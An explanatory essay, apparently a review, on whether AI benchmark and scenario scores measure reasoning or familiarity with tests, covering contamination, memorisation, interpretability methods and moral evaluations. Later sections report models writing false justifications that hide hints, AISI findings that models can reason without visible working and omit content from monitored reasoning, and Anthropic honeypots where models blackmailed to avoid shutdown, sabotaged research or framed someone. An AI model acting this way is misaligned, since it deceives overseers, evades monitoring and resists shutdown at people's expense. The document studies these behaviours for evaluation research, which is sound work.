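To correct for unequal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same examples of the task before comparing scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, newer models had seemed to achieve higher accuracy than older ones with the same amount of pre-training computation. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same trend. Many "emergent" abilities had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, and that pattern largely disappeared too. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show that more recent progress comes from practice with tests.

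Practice doesn't explain every improvement. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained further. On ordinary tests, those versions scored 27 percent higher on average. After all the models practiced the task through reinforcement learning, the lead almost vanished. But models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. Olmo 3's training on murder mysteries also used a stronger model's reasoning. Its improvement may therefore include some real skill, but True Detective was too difficult to show whether it does.

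The 20 points Olmo 3 gained on MuSR reflect a real improvement at solving MuSR mysteries, because it solves new ones better. But the gain is misleading if it is taken as a measure of general reasoning, or as evidence that Olmo 3 is better than a model that hasn't practised on similar questions. A score on ethical dilemmas could mislead in the same way if a developer had trained the model on similar dilemmas.

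Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may not need models that generalise far beyond their training if they can train them on every common task. This is a reasonable plan for a model that drafts routine letters, but less reassuring for one that assesses patients, because training is least likely to have covered rare combinations of symptoms.

A test can be designed to distinguish useful practice from copying a procedure. *GDPevo* (2026) gives AI agents groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing in the same simulated company. It spreads individual rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the test. For example, an agent might learn from one task that large refunds need a manager's approval and from another that foreign orders take longer, then be tested on a large refund for a foreign order. If one training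 task demonstrated the whole procedure, the agent might succeed just by reusing it as a template. The training tasks still need to be relevant to the test, because otherwise failure wouldn't show that the agent was unable to learn.

### Memorised facts that models can't use

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, found a case where training on scenarios helped very little with similar questions, unlike in the MuSR experiment. They invented 500 facts, such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake", and wrote each in ten different ways. They trained ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to complete these sentences from the first verb onwards.

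After training, the models completed 76 to 87 percent of the sentences word for word. The researchers then tested the same facts with differently phrased sentences, and the models got only 10 to 24 percent right. For the fact about Paxton, for example, the new sentence described the director's presentation to Helen and Blake, and the model had to supply the director's name at the end.

The format was part of the problem. When the researchers added 30 percent of the new sentences to the training data, the models got 16 to 31 percent of the remaining ones right. A model would also lose the mark if it gave the right name and then kept writing. And the models had practised something different from what the test required. In the example above, "Paxton" comes before the verb, so the model practised continuing after the name but never producing it. Earlier work has shown that models trained on "A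 is B" often can't complete "B is A". Ma and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the ten versions of each fact didn't all present it in the same order, but it could still explain part of the result.

The experiment doesn't support their broad conclusion that models rely on superficial memory and lack "scenario cognition", the ability to tell who plays which role in a situation. The original sentence wasn't in the prompt, so the models had to retrieve the fact from training before they could answer questions about roles. A scenario-based test question includes the facts. In *MemoReason*, where models always had the text, even small ones answered most questions about invented people correctly.

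As a second test, Ma and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a role and a name belonged together. The probe did poorly for every model. But the main version was linear, so it scored the role and the name separately and added the scores, and a classifier like that can't easily represent whether two things match. The team reports that more flexible probes supported the same conclusion.

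*FineTuneBench* (2024) found a similar gap in older commercial models. After training, OpenAI's models could repeat new question-and-answer pairs almost perfectly. On questions that used the same facts differently, the best improvement was from 38 to 45 percent. No model improved on questions that combined facts from two training examples. One model had memorised that the temperature on a certain day was 103 degrees, and gave the same answer when the researchers changed the date to one in 2030.

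These results are compatible with the large gains on MuSR. Olmo 3 practised a method, with the reasoning written out, and every new mystery contained the facts needed to solve it. The models in the other two studies practised repeating particular facts, so they became good at that but got little practice at using the facts.

### Turning up memorisation

Researchers can also vary how strongly a model memorises while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, do this by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They use

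*L* = (1 − *α*)*L*ₛ + *αL*ₘ

where *L*ₛ is the ordinary loss and *L*ₘ is a sharpened version that puts more pressure on the model to be confident about the right next token. When *α* is 0, training is normal. As *α* rises towards 1, the pressure to memorise grows.

The researchers inserted exact copies of 50 items from each of five benchmarks, with the answers, into the training data. They kept 950 other items from each benchmark out. Across six older models, raising *α* from 0 to 1 improved accuracy on the copied items by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Accuracy on the unseen items hardly changed. For example, DistilGPT2 went from 43.6 to 43.1 percent on the unseen items of ARC, the school science test.

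A model can memorise the answers to some items of a test without getting better at the rest, as Olmo 3 did with exact copies of MBPP problems. If a tester knows which items were in the training data, and the model does much better on those than on equally difficult items it hasn't seen, it has probably memorised answers. The absence of such a gap doesn't rule out soft contamination, which raised scores on both halves of MuSR equally.

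Every model had the 50 items in its training data, including those with *α* at 0, so the study can't show whether inserting these items helped a little with the others. It shows only that stronger memorisation gave no further benefit. The models are also far weaker than current ones, which might learn more about a test from the same 50 examples.

### Training vignettes made from exam questions

In medicine, developers produce practice vignettes on a large scale. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes turning general open models into medical ones using about 600,000 training examples. About 217,000 came from public collections of medical questions, mostly exam questions, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated most of the rest.

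To make each new exam question, the team gave GPT-OSS-120B five random examples from the public collections. They told the model to write a completely new question, using the examples as a guide to format, difficulty and clinical depth. This produced about 215,000 questions, many of them vignettes. The examples came only from the parts of the collections meant for training. By design, the new vignettes have the same template as the questions in the corresponding tests.

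The team filtered the training data in two steps. They first flagged any example that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question. They then lined up the two texts token by token and removed the example if they differed by no more than half. The second step keeps vignettes that share only a stock phrase with a test question. But a thorough rewording, like the one about the schoolteacher, would stay in the training data because it shares no run of eight tokens with the original. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that their method compares wording, not meaning, and that GPT-OSS-120B may have paraphrased or generalised test content.

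Apertus-70B, the strongest of their fully open models, improved from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on MedQA, whose training questions were among the examples. It also improved from 12.3 to 16.9 percent on MedXpertQA, a harder test that contributed no training questions. The researchers take the second improvement as a sign that contamination didn't cause the gains. Memorised answers are indeed unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but MedXpertQA is also a multiple-choice medical exam, so general practice with such questions could have helped on both.

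To see which data mattered, the team retrained Apertus-70B several times, leaving out one part of the data each time:

| Training data | MedQA | MedXpertQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.6 | 12.3 | 43.7 |
| Everything | 68.6 | 16.9 | 51.9 |
| Without the generated exam questions | 66.5 | 15.6 | 52.0 |
| Without the public question collections | 65.1 | 17.2 | 40.2 |

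Training without the generated exam-style vignettes lowered scores by about 2 points on MedQA and 1 on MedXpertQA, which is within the margin of error. So there is little sign that these vignettes inflated the scores much, perhaps because the model was already trained on 217,000 real questions.

The public collections made a bigger difference, with the largest effect on HealthBench, where the model writes free answers to health questions and another model grades them against criteria written by physicians. Leaving the collections out lowered the score by nearly 12 points. Since HealthBench is so different from an exam, this is evidence that the collections taught the model more than how to pass exams. But they also include several thousand health questions from the general public, which are closer to the questions in HealthBench.

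The same training didn't help EuroLLM-22B. Its MedQA score fell from 66.6 to 63.2 percent, and its MedXpertQA score stayed at 14.6 percent.

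## Can a model's written reasoning or internal activity show how it got the answer?

To learn whether short cases make doctors weigh evidence, researchers had doctors think aloud. Reasoning models leave a similar record when they write out steps before answering. On the cough vignette, a model's steps might compare the date of the first tablet with the start of the cough. A tester would then know that the dates came up, which the answer "lisinopril" alone doesn't show, but not whether the comparison led to the answer.

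### Right answers with false steps

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checked how often models reached a right answer through a bad argument. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and asked for solutions in numbered steps. The set excluded questions that needed only a remembered fact. For each of the 237 solutions, they recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, which step, if any, contained the first false claim.

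The models gave 154 correct answers, and 24 of those solutions contained a false step. In eight, the model was exploring an idea or later corrected the mistake. In seven, the false claim was a side remark, and in another seven, a mathematical slip didn't affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two. In one of these, the model had to count how many of a set of values were below 14, and wrongly argued that the values came in identical pairs. The two values it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both are below 14 and the count was still right.

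So on these questions a right answer almost always came with a sound argument. The labels are uncertain, though, because physicists and a pair of AI models labelled the solutions independently and agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The models also had to produce an exact answer, which left little room for luck. On a four-option vignette, a bad argument will lead to the right option more often. A sound argument also doesn't rule out recall, because Humanity's Last Exam is public and a model that had memorised a worked solution would write out a sound argument.

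Experts take a long time to check steps, so researchers often use another model as the grader. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight such graders. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions that a grader flagged and the share of sound ones that it passed. The graders averaged 64 percent when they were given only the solution and 80 percent when they also had the correct answer. But a program that ignored the steps and compared the final answers would have scored 89 percent. Having the correct answer helped the graders catch solutions with wrong answers, but not the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps.

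The team then told seven of the graders that a wrong answer was correct. When a faulty solution reached that same wrong answer, the share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the graders had the true answer. In 177 cases, a grader had correctly identified the first false step before seeing any answer, but in 98 of those it passed the solution once it was given a false answer that matched the conclusion. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and the graders usually blamed a step in the middle of the argument. A grader that is given an answer may therefore be judging mostly the conclusion, even when it reports on the steps.

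*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to score medical reasoning without giving the grading models a reference answer. The scale, REACT-AI, covers 13 skills, such as building a list of possible diagnoses and recognising uncertainty. Graders give each skill 1 to 3 points by matching the text to written descriptions of each level. Models from six developers will answer five new vignettes, with and without extended reasoning. Medical students and experienced clinicians will answer the same five, and the models will then answer 100 more.

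This is a protocol, and the team expects results in winter 2027. By June 2026 it had collected 173 students' scripts but hadn't opened them, and it had generated no answers from models. The team will hide the scale from the expert clinicians, because anyone who knew that it rewards reflection would write more about uncertainty. But the team will also prompt everyone, including the models, to reason about all four areas that the scale covers, and reflection is one of them. A model may therefore discuss its uncertainty only because it was prompted to, which may make the results harder to interpret.

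### Sound steps and faithful steps

Agha and colleagues also say that their scale rates the quality of the written reasoning, not whether it matches the model's internal computation. Nwadike and colleagues call these two properties validity and faithfulness. Steps are valid if each is correct, they fit together, and they support the conclusion. They are faithful if they reflect the information the model relied on. A model that would have answered "lisinopril" regardless of the dates could still write a valid comparison of them.

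The main argument for scoring a model's reasoning process is that a total score can't show where the model goes wrong. Written steps also allow checks that a bare answer doesn't, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a proof through a checker or replaying a record of the tools the model used. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost the ability to speak. Without his speech device, other people couldn't have followed his reasoning. Researchers outside the companies that make commercial models are in a similar position, because they usually can't inspect the models' internal activity.

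That is a good reason to read the steps, but they may not show how the model got its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a news report, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. If the vignette included the hint "it's the lisinopril," a model could copy that answer and then write a textbook explanation about the dates to justify it.

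Nwadike and colleagues reply that such experiments set too high a standard, because steps can affect an answer without mentioning everything else that affected it. They cite Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. According to Exame, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test for some models. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and train models to improve it, rather than discard written reasoning because it is imperfect. This is sensible advice for developers, but a tester who has to interpret a score now needs to know whether the steps mattered on that item.

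That is harder to assume with newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, studies how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

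Models now need to write less to solve problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

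The cough vignette would take a student far less than 40 minutes. If a model can solve it without writing anything, it doesn't need its written steps, and they may only justify an answer it had already reached. The same doubt applied to the Saarland medical students, who explained their choices after making them. When a model can't solve a problem without writing, the steps probably help produce the answer, so written reasoning is better evidence on hard items than on easy ones. A tester can check whether an item requires written steps by also asking the model for an immediate answer. If the model gets the item right both ways, it didn't need the steps. If it gets the item right only after writing them, the tester can change a date in the steps and see whether the answer changes to match.

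An immediate answer isn't evidence of recall, either, since a model may use the deciding details without writing about them.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

Influence functions avoid relying on the model's own account. They estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The direct method would be to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model in three steps:

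1. Find the direction in which giving a document slightly more importance would push the model's weights.
2. Adjust this push for the rest of the training data. If moving a weight would sharply increase the error on other documents, that weight will hardly move.
3. Calculate how much the adjusted change in the weights would raise or lower the probability of the answer.

The formula is

*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

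Here *θ* is the set of weights, *L* is the model's error on document *x*, and *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability. ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight, and *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the total error curves as the weights change. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

A model with a single weight illustrates the first two steps. Suppose training minimises half the average squared distance between the weight and a list of numbers. The weight settles at their average, say 4. If the number 10 is on the list, ∇*L* for it is 4 − 10 = −6, and *H* is 1. Giving the 10 slightly more importance therefore raises the weight at a rate of 6, while giving more importance to a 4 leaves the weight unchanged.

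A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate *H*. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* scored five million documents against 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems for each of two models. In a smaller test of the method, removing the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it lowered its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

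To compare factual answers with worked solutions, the researchers looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions: answer found (%) | Mathematics problems: answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55 | 7 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 | 0 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found the result of at least one step in documents that ranked lower, so these results weren't simply missing from the sample. By contrast, documents explaining how to calculate a line's slope appeared among the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The same documents influenced many problems of one kind. Questions that looked similar but needed no calculation mostly lacked this pattern, so a shared layout can't fully explain it.

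The main weakness is the sample, which covers only a small part of the training text. The models might have relied on a few rare documents outside it that contained the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and the influence of the slope documents supports their view. The researchers also left out fine-tuning, where current models may learn many of their methods.

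The result is good evidence that these two models applied a familiar procedure instead of retrieving a stored answer, but not that they did fresh analysis, since a slope problem only requires putting new numbers into a known formula. The same method could help show how a model answered the cough vignette. If the most influential documents were lists of side effects, the model probably relied on the link between lisinopril and coughing. If they were cases about other drugs in which a doctor compared dates, it probably followed that procedure. But testers would need the training data, which few developers publish.

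### One direction for reasoning and recall

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it processes a question. At each layer of the network, this activity is a list of numbers. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction in these numbers separates questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for memory. If they are right, a tester might be able to use that direction to tell whether a model is reasoning or recalling.

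Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the claim on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose activity consists of 1,024 numbers at each of 28 layers. The reasoning group was 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and the recall group was 200 trivia questions. Nabi averaged the activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then gave each new question a single score for how far its activity lay along that direction. At the best layer, this score sorted 99.75 percent of the questions correctly, as many as a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers.

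But a classifier that saw only the words of the questions got 96 percent right. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so a direction that separates them may reflect only the subject. In an earlier version of the comparison, question length alone correctly sorted about 96.5 percent. Nabi also measured the activity at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, and labelled each question by its source rather than by how the model solved it, so a GSM8K problem that the model had memorised would still count as reasoning.

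The direction also changed with training. Nabi compared the model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning. The two groups were still perfectly separable, but the new direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the old one, an angle of about 63 degrees. A detector built for one version of a model may therefore not work on the next. The study used one small model and 400 questions, so larger models may behave differently.

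Questions of the same type would make a better test. A researcher could train a model on half of a set of vignettes, hold out the other half, and look for a direction in its internal activity that separates the two halves when the model answers both correctly. Differences in subject and vocabulary would then be much less useful for telling the halves apart.

### Everyday scenarios and one-word changes

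Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, altered test scenarios and also changed a model's internal activity. They tested people on the scenarios too, which many studies of altered questions don't do. Each of their 433 items describes an everyday event in a few short sentences, with a blank to fill from two options. The blank is either the event's outcome or its cause. In one item, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the options are that the soup gets warmer or colder. In another version, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder.

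The 142 people, recruited online, averaged 71 percent, where guessing would give 50. Of the 46 models, Gemma 4 12B resembled them most closely. It scored only 61 percent, but it tended to do well and badly on the same kinds of questions as people did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, but the correlation was lower for individual questions.

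Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Both also did better on questions about compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby object, such as a painting. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People chose correctly 64 percent of the time for distant cities and 58 percent for nearby objects.

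In another set of items, the researchers changed only a detail that shouldn't matter. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people said the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 percent said the stew would get colder.

A score that far below 50 percent can't come from guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan also gave a second group of people some questions twice, and they tended to repeat their errors. (The paper describes this retest inconsistently. It gives the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another, and says that only wrongly answered questions came back, which would leave no correct first answers for the comparison it reports.)

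Some of these errors may come from reasonable readings. People usually turn on a stove to heat something, and a writer who mentions both a stove and a stew probably means that Ali is cooking the stew. Coffee more often sits in a cup on a table. A reader who fills in the story this way gets the item wrong by assuming what the writer meant. A model might do the same when it takes a changed detail for the writer's mistake.

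### Switching off parts of the model

To find out what made the models resemble people, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads (which they often call neurons), the parts of a network that pass information between words. They took an item such as "The painting is North of Ali" and wrote two kinds of variant. One kind changed the relation that decides the answer, such as north to south, and the other replaced an irrelevant detail, such as the painting with a mountain.

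They then ran the original item through the model but replaced the activity of one head with its activity on a variant. If this changed the model's preference between the two options, the head carried information about the relation when the activity came from the "south" version, and about the content when it came from the "mountain" version. They ranked the heads by which kind of variant had the larger effect, and called those at the relation end abstraction-sensitive and those at the content end content-sensitive.

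When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive attention heads, Gemma's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern was similar across the 15 models examined. Compared with activity in the abstraction-sensitive heads, activity in the content-sensitive heads also better predicted which items people would find hard. This advantage was small after controlling for item type, word frequency and the model's own answers.

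The switching-off experiment does not cleanly isolate human-like pattern matching. Removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than removing randomly chosen heads. The content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, where removing a head affects every later layer, and the random heads were not matched for layer. A model that can no longer distinguish the objects in a story, such as soup and a painting, will stop resembling people whatever method it was using. The experiment does show that the models depended on the particular objects in the story and not only on the abstract relation between them.

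Swapping internal activity between runs could be useful on scenario items in general. A tester could run an open model on the cough vignette with the drug started before the cough, run it again with the drug started after, and copy activity from one run into the other. If the answer changed, the tester would have found where in the model the dates affect the answer. This would be stronger evidence than the model's written claim that it considered the dates.

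### If people match patterns too

Studdiford and Lupyan dispute the common criticism that a failure after a small change proves a model is only matching patterns. People fail on many of the same changes, so by that standard people don't reason either, which they find dubious. People's errors are also too consistent to dismiss as lapses of attention. In the models, human-like answers depended on attention heads that respond to a question's content. They infer that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

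They argue that this is often a good way to think, because what happens next in everyday life usually depends on the particular things involved. An abstract rule that ignores those things may be less useful than knowledge of stoves and stews. They don't deny that people can reason abstractly. Someone who says the painting is now south of Ali can stop, think again and see the mistake. They also don't deny that models have abstract representations, since they found heads that respond to them.

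The step from models to people is the weakest part of the argument. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and researchers switched off components only in models, not in people. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human errors without sharing the process that produced them. The similar errors make a common mechanism more plausible, but the results from Gemma's heads are little evidence about the human brain.

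Pattern matching, as Studdiford and Lupyan use the term, is also broader than pattern-matched recall. It responds to the whole situation, including the deciding details, and can draw on knowledge at many levels of abstraction. Even if all human reasoning works this way, a tester can still ask whether the date affected the answer.

Their results strengthen the case for giving both versions of an altered item to people as well as models. If fewer than 1 percent of people choose the expected answer about the stew, the item may be measuring how readers fill in a story.

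But resemblance to people isn't a measure of good reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent on the everyday scenarios and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, both well above the human average. Their answers were less like people's because they avoided many common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect these models' internal activity, so they don't know whether the models used a more abstract method or better-chosen patterns, but they favour better patterns as the simpler explanation. Human performance is therefore a useful comparison for an evaluation but not a ceiling, and succeeding where people usually fail isn't in itself a reason to mark a model down.

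## Do scenarios about conduct test an AI's principles or its familiarity with the test?

A medical vignette tests whether a model can find the right answer. In a scenario about conduct, the acceptable answer is often obvious, and testers want to know whether the model would act on it. They use three kinds of item, shown here in invented versions about an AI assistant at a travel agency:

| Kind of item | Invented version |
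|---|---|
| Stating a rule | Should an AI assistant tell its employer about its own mistakes? |
| Judging a described case | An AI assistant has booked 40 guests into a hotel for the wrong week. Its manager asks for a summary of the day's work. What should the summary include? |
| Acting in a simulated case | The model gets an inbox, a booking tool and 30 requests. One email shows that a booking it made that morning is for the wrong week. At the end, the manager asks for a summary of the day's work. |

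A model could answer "yes" to the question about the rule, then end its simulated day by reporting that all 30 bookings went well. It may have overlooked the email. It may have noticed the mistake but written the sort of summary managers usually like, without applying the rule about honesty. Or it may have left the mistake out to hide it. The model can fail in these ways only in the simulation, because in the described case it is told about the mistake and asked what to do.

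A large part of the difficulty in these scenarios is picking out which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did worse than people when a scenario didn't highlight its morally relevant facts. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that misbehaved in simulated office jobs had scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement.

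### Moral questionnaires

Psychologists measure attitudes by asking people how much they agree with statements, for example that women try to control men. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters and counted the words that fit gender stereotypes. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users whose profiles were otherwise the same. To test morality, they asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas.

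The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores didn't predict how models behaved in the realistic tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. The answers could also depend on the order of the options. When the researchers reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

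Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, the questionnaire measures whether the model recognises a sensitive question. The negative correlations are less certain than the scores' failure to predict conduct, because the comparison covered only 16 models and one task per questionnaire, and counting stereotyped words is a crude measure of sexism. Even so, anyone who uses such a score as evidence of conduct has to show that it predicts conduct.

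People's professed values, like those of models, are a poor guide to their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a questionnaire about values, followed by dilemmas based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each dilemma had four possible actions, each reflecting a different value. The correlation between the values they professed in the questionnaire and the values reflected in their chosen actions was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

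That small difference doesn't show that models are more hypocritical than people. The ten models made almost identical choices overall, and their choices correlated at 0.99 with the average human choices. Some actions may have been better advice, whatever the chooser's values. The dilemmas are also only descriptions, so they can't show what a model would do if it had to act.

### Training on dilemmas like those in the test

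Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several developers misbehaved when they had to act in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, an AI working for a company learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and has information it could use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

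They measured how often a model misbehaved in three "honeypots", scenarios that offer a tempting chance to do so. The scenarios involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average.

The team first tried training on dilemmas that resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The team kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test, the rate fell only to 15 percent.

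They then generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and think carefully about its role, and removed those instructions before training. The model still resisted in every example, but it spent more of its response explaining the values behind its choice. Training on the best version of these responses cut the rate to about 3 percent.

Finally, they tried conversations in which the user has the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company wants to let automated defences take bigger steps without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and alternatives, and says people who know the grid should make the decision.

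| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like dilemmas: the model resists | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like dilemmas: the model resists and explains its values | 29 | about 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1 |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

The advice matched the largest set of test-like dilemmas using about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an automated assessment that covers many kinds of misconduct besides the three in the honeypots.

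### Why the advice is better evidence

When training examples resemble the test, a model may score better by learning something very narrow. It could learn that when a story contains a threatened AI and a compromising secret, the AI leaves the secret alone. A model that learned only this would pass the blackmail test, but the lesson would be useless in almost any other situation. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but didn't reduce misconduct on the broader assessment.

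The advice conversations can't teach that lesson. In them, somebody else faces the choice, nobody threatens the AI, and the AI only has to talk, whereas in the honeypots it has to act. If a model trained on these conversations does better on the honeypots, it must have learned something that applies in both settings, such as a reason for not evading oversight. As with the transfer criterion, the less the training resembles the test, the harder it is to explain an improvement in conduct by familiarity.

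The quality of the advice mattered too. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The improvement must therefore have come from what the advice said, not from practice at giving it.

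The advice scenarios and the honeypots do have something in common, though. In both, someone could reach a goal by breaking the rules, and the approved response is not to. Claude also wrote the advice scenarios after reading a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, which was models taking extreme action to advance their own interests. The experiment shows transfer from advising to acting on one type of moral problem, and only the broader assessment gives evidence about other types.

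Another possible explanation is that the model became less likely to act at all. The honeypots count harmful actions, so a model that did as little as possible would get a perfect score. A tester could check this by adding versions in which the bold action is right, for example because the manager has authorised it.

The results also don't prove that the model acts on the values it writes about. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always justified their answers to moral dilemmas in the language of mature ethical principles, but some models' justifications didn't match the actions they chose. Sonnet 4's actions did change along with its explanations, so it had learned more than the rhetoric. It is harder to tell whether the explanations caused the better actions, since the new responses may have differed from the old ones in other ways too.

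Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before giving them examples of good behaviour to copy. Two models given the same examples could learn different values, depending on which principles the documents described. A test that resembles the examples might not reveal the difference.

### Reciting the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. However, a model trained this way may learn to recite the constitution without following it.

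To check, the researchers compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of these documents. They measured how well each model recalled facts about the constitution and answered open-ended questions about its values, and how often it committed blackmail. Models that recalled more facts also tended to give better open-ended answers and commit blackmail less often. The researchers conclude that the models had internalised the content to some extent.

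The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the amount of training could explain it. A model trained on more documents will recall more facts, and if the stories also improve its conduct, recall and conduct will rise together even if neither affects the other. It would be more informative to compare models that were trained on the same amount but recall different amounts.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that later reinforcement learning improved factual recall of the constitution but didn't raise alignment scores on the open-ended questions. They say they don't fully understand why, but the result means a tester can't treat better recall as a sign of better values.

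Two further results suggest that the models hadn't fully adopted the principles as their own. After training, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often in a honeypot when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The AI's name should be irrelevant, so this is a failure of stability. A model that behaves well mainly when the story calls it Claude has learned how a character behaves, and may not behave that way in every role users give it.

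### The same company wrote the training and the tests

Anthropic wrote the constitution, produced the training data, designed the honeypots and the broader assessment, and sells the models. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the company published unflattering findings. But its researchers may have shared assumptions about what misconduct looks like, which would affect both what they trained for and what they tested.

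Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and compared the results on the honeypots. Choosing data by its results on a test fits the training to that test, even if no test item enters the training data, so the honeypots were not fully held out. The models' pre-training data at least did not include the blackmail scenario, because pre-training ended before Anthropic published it.

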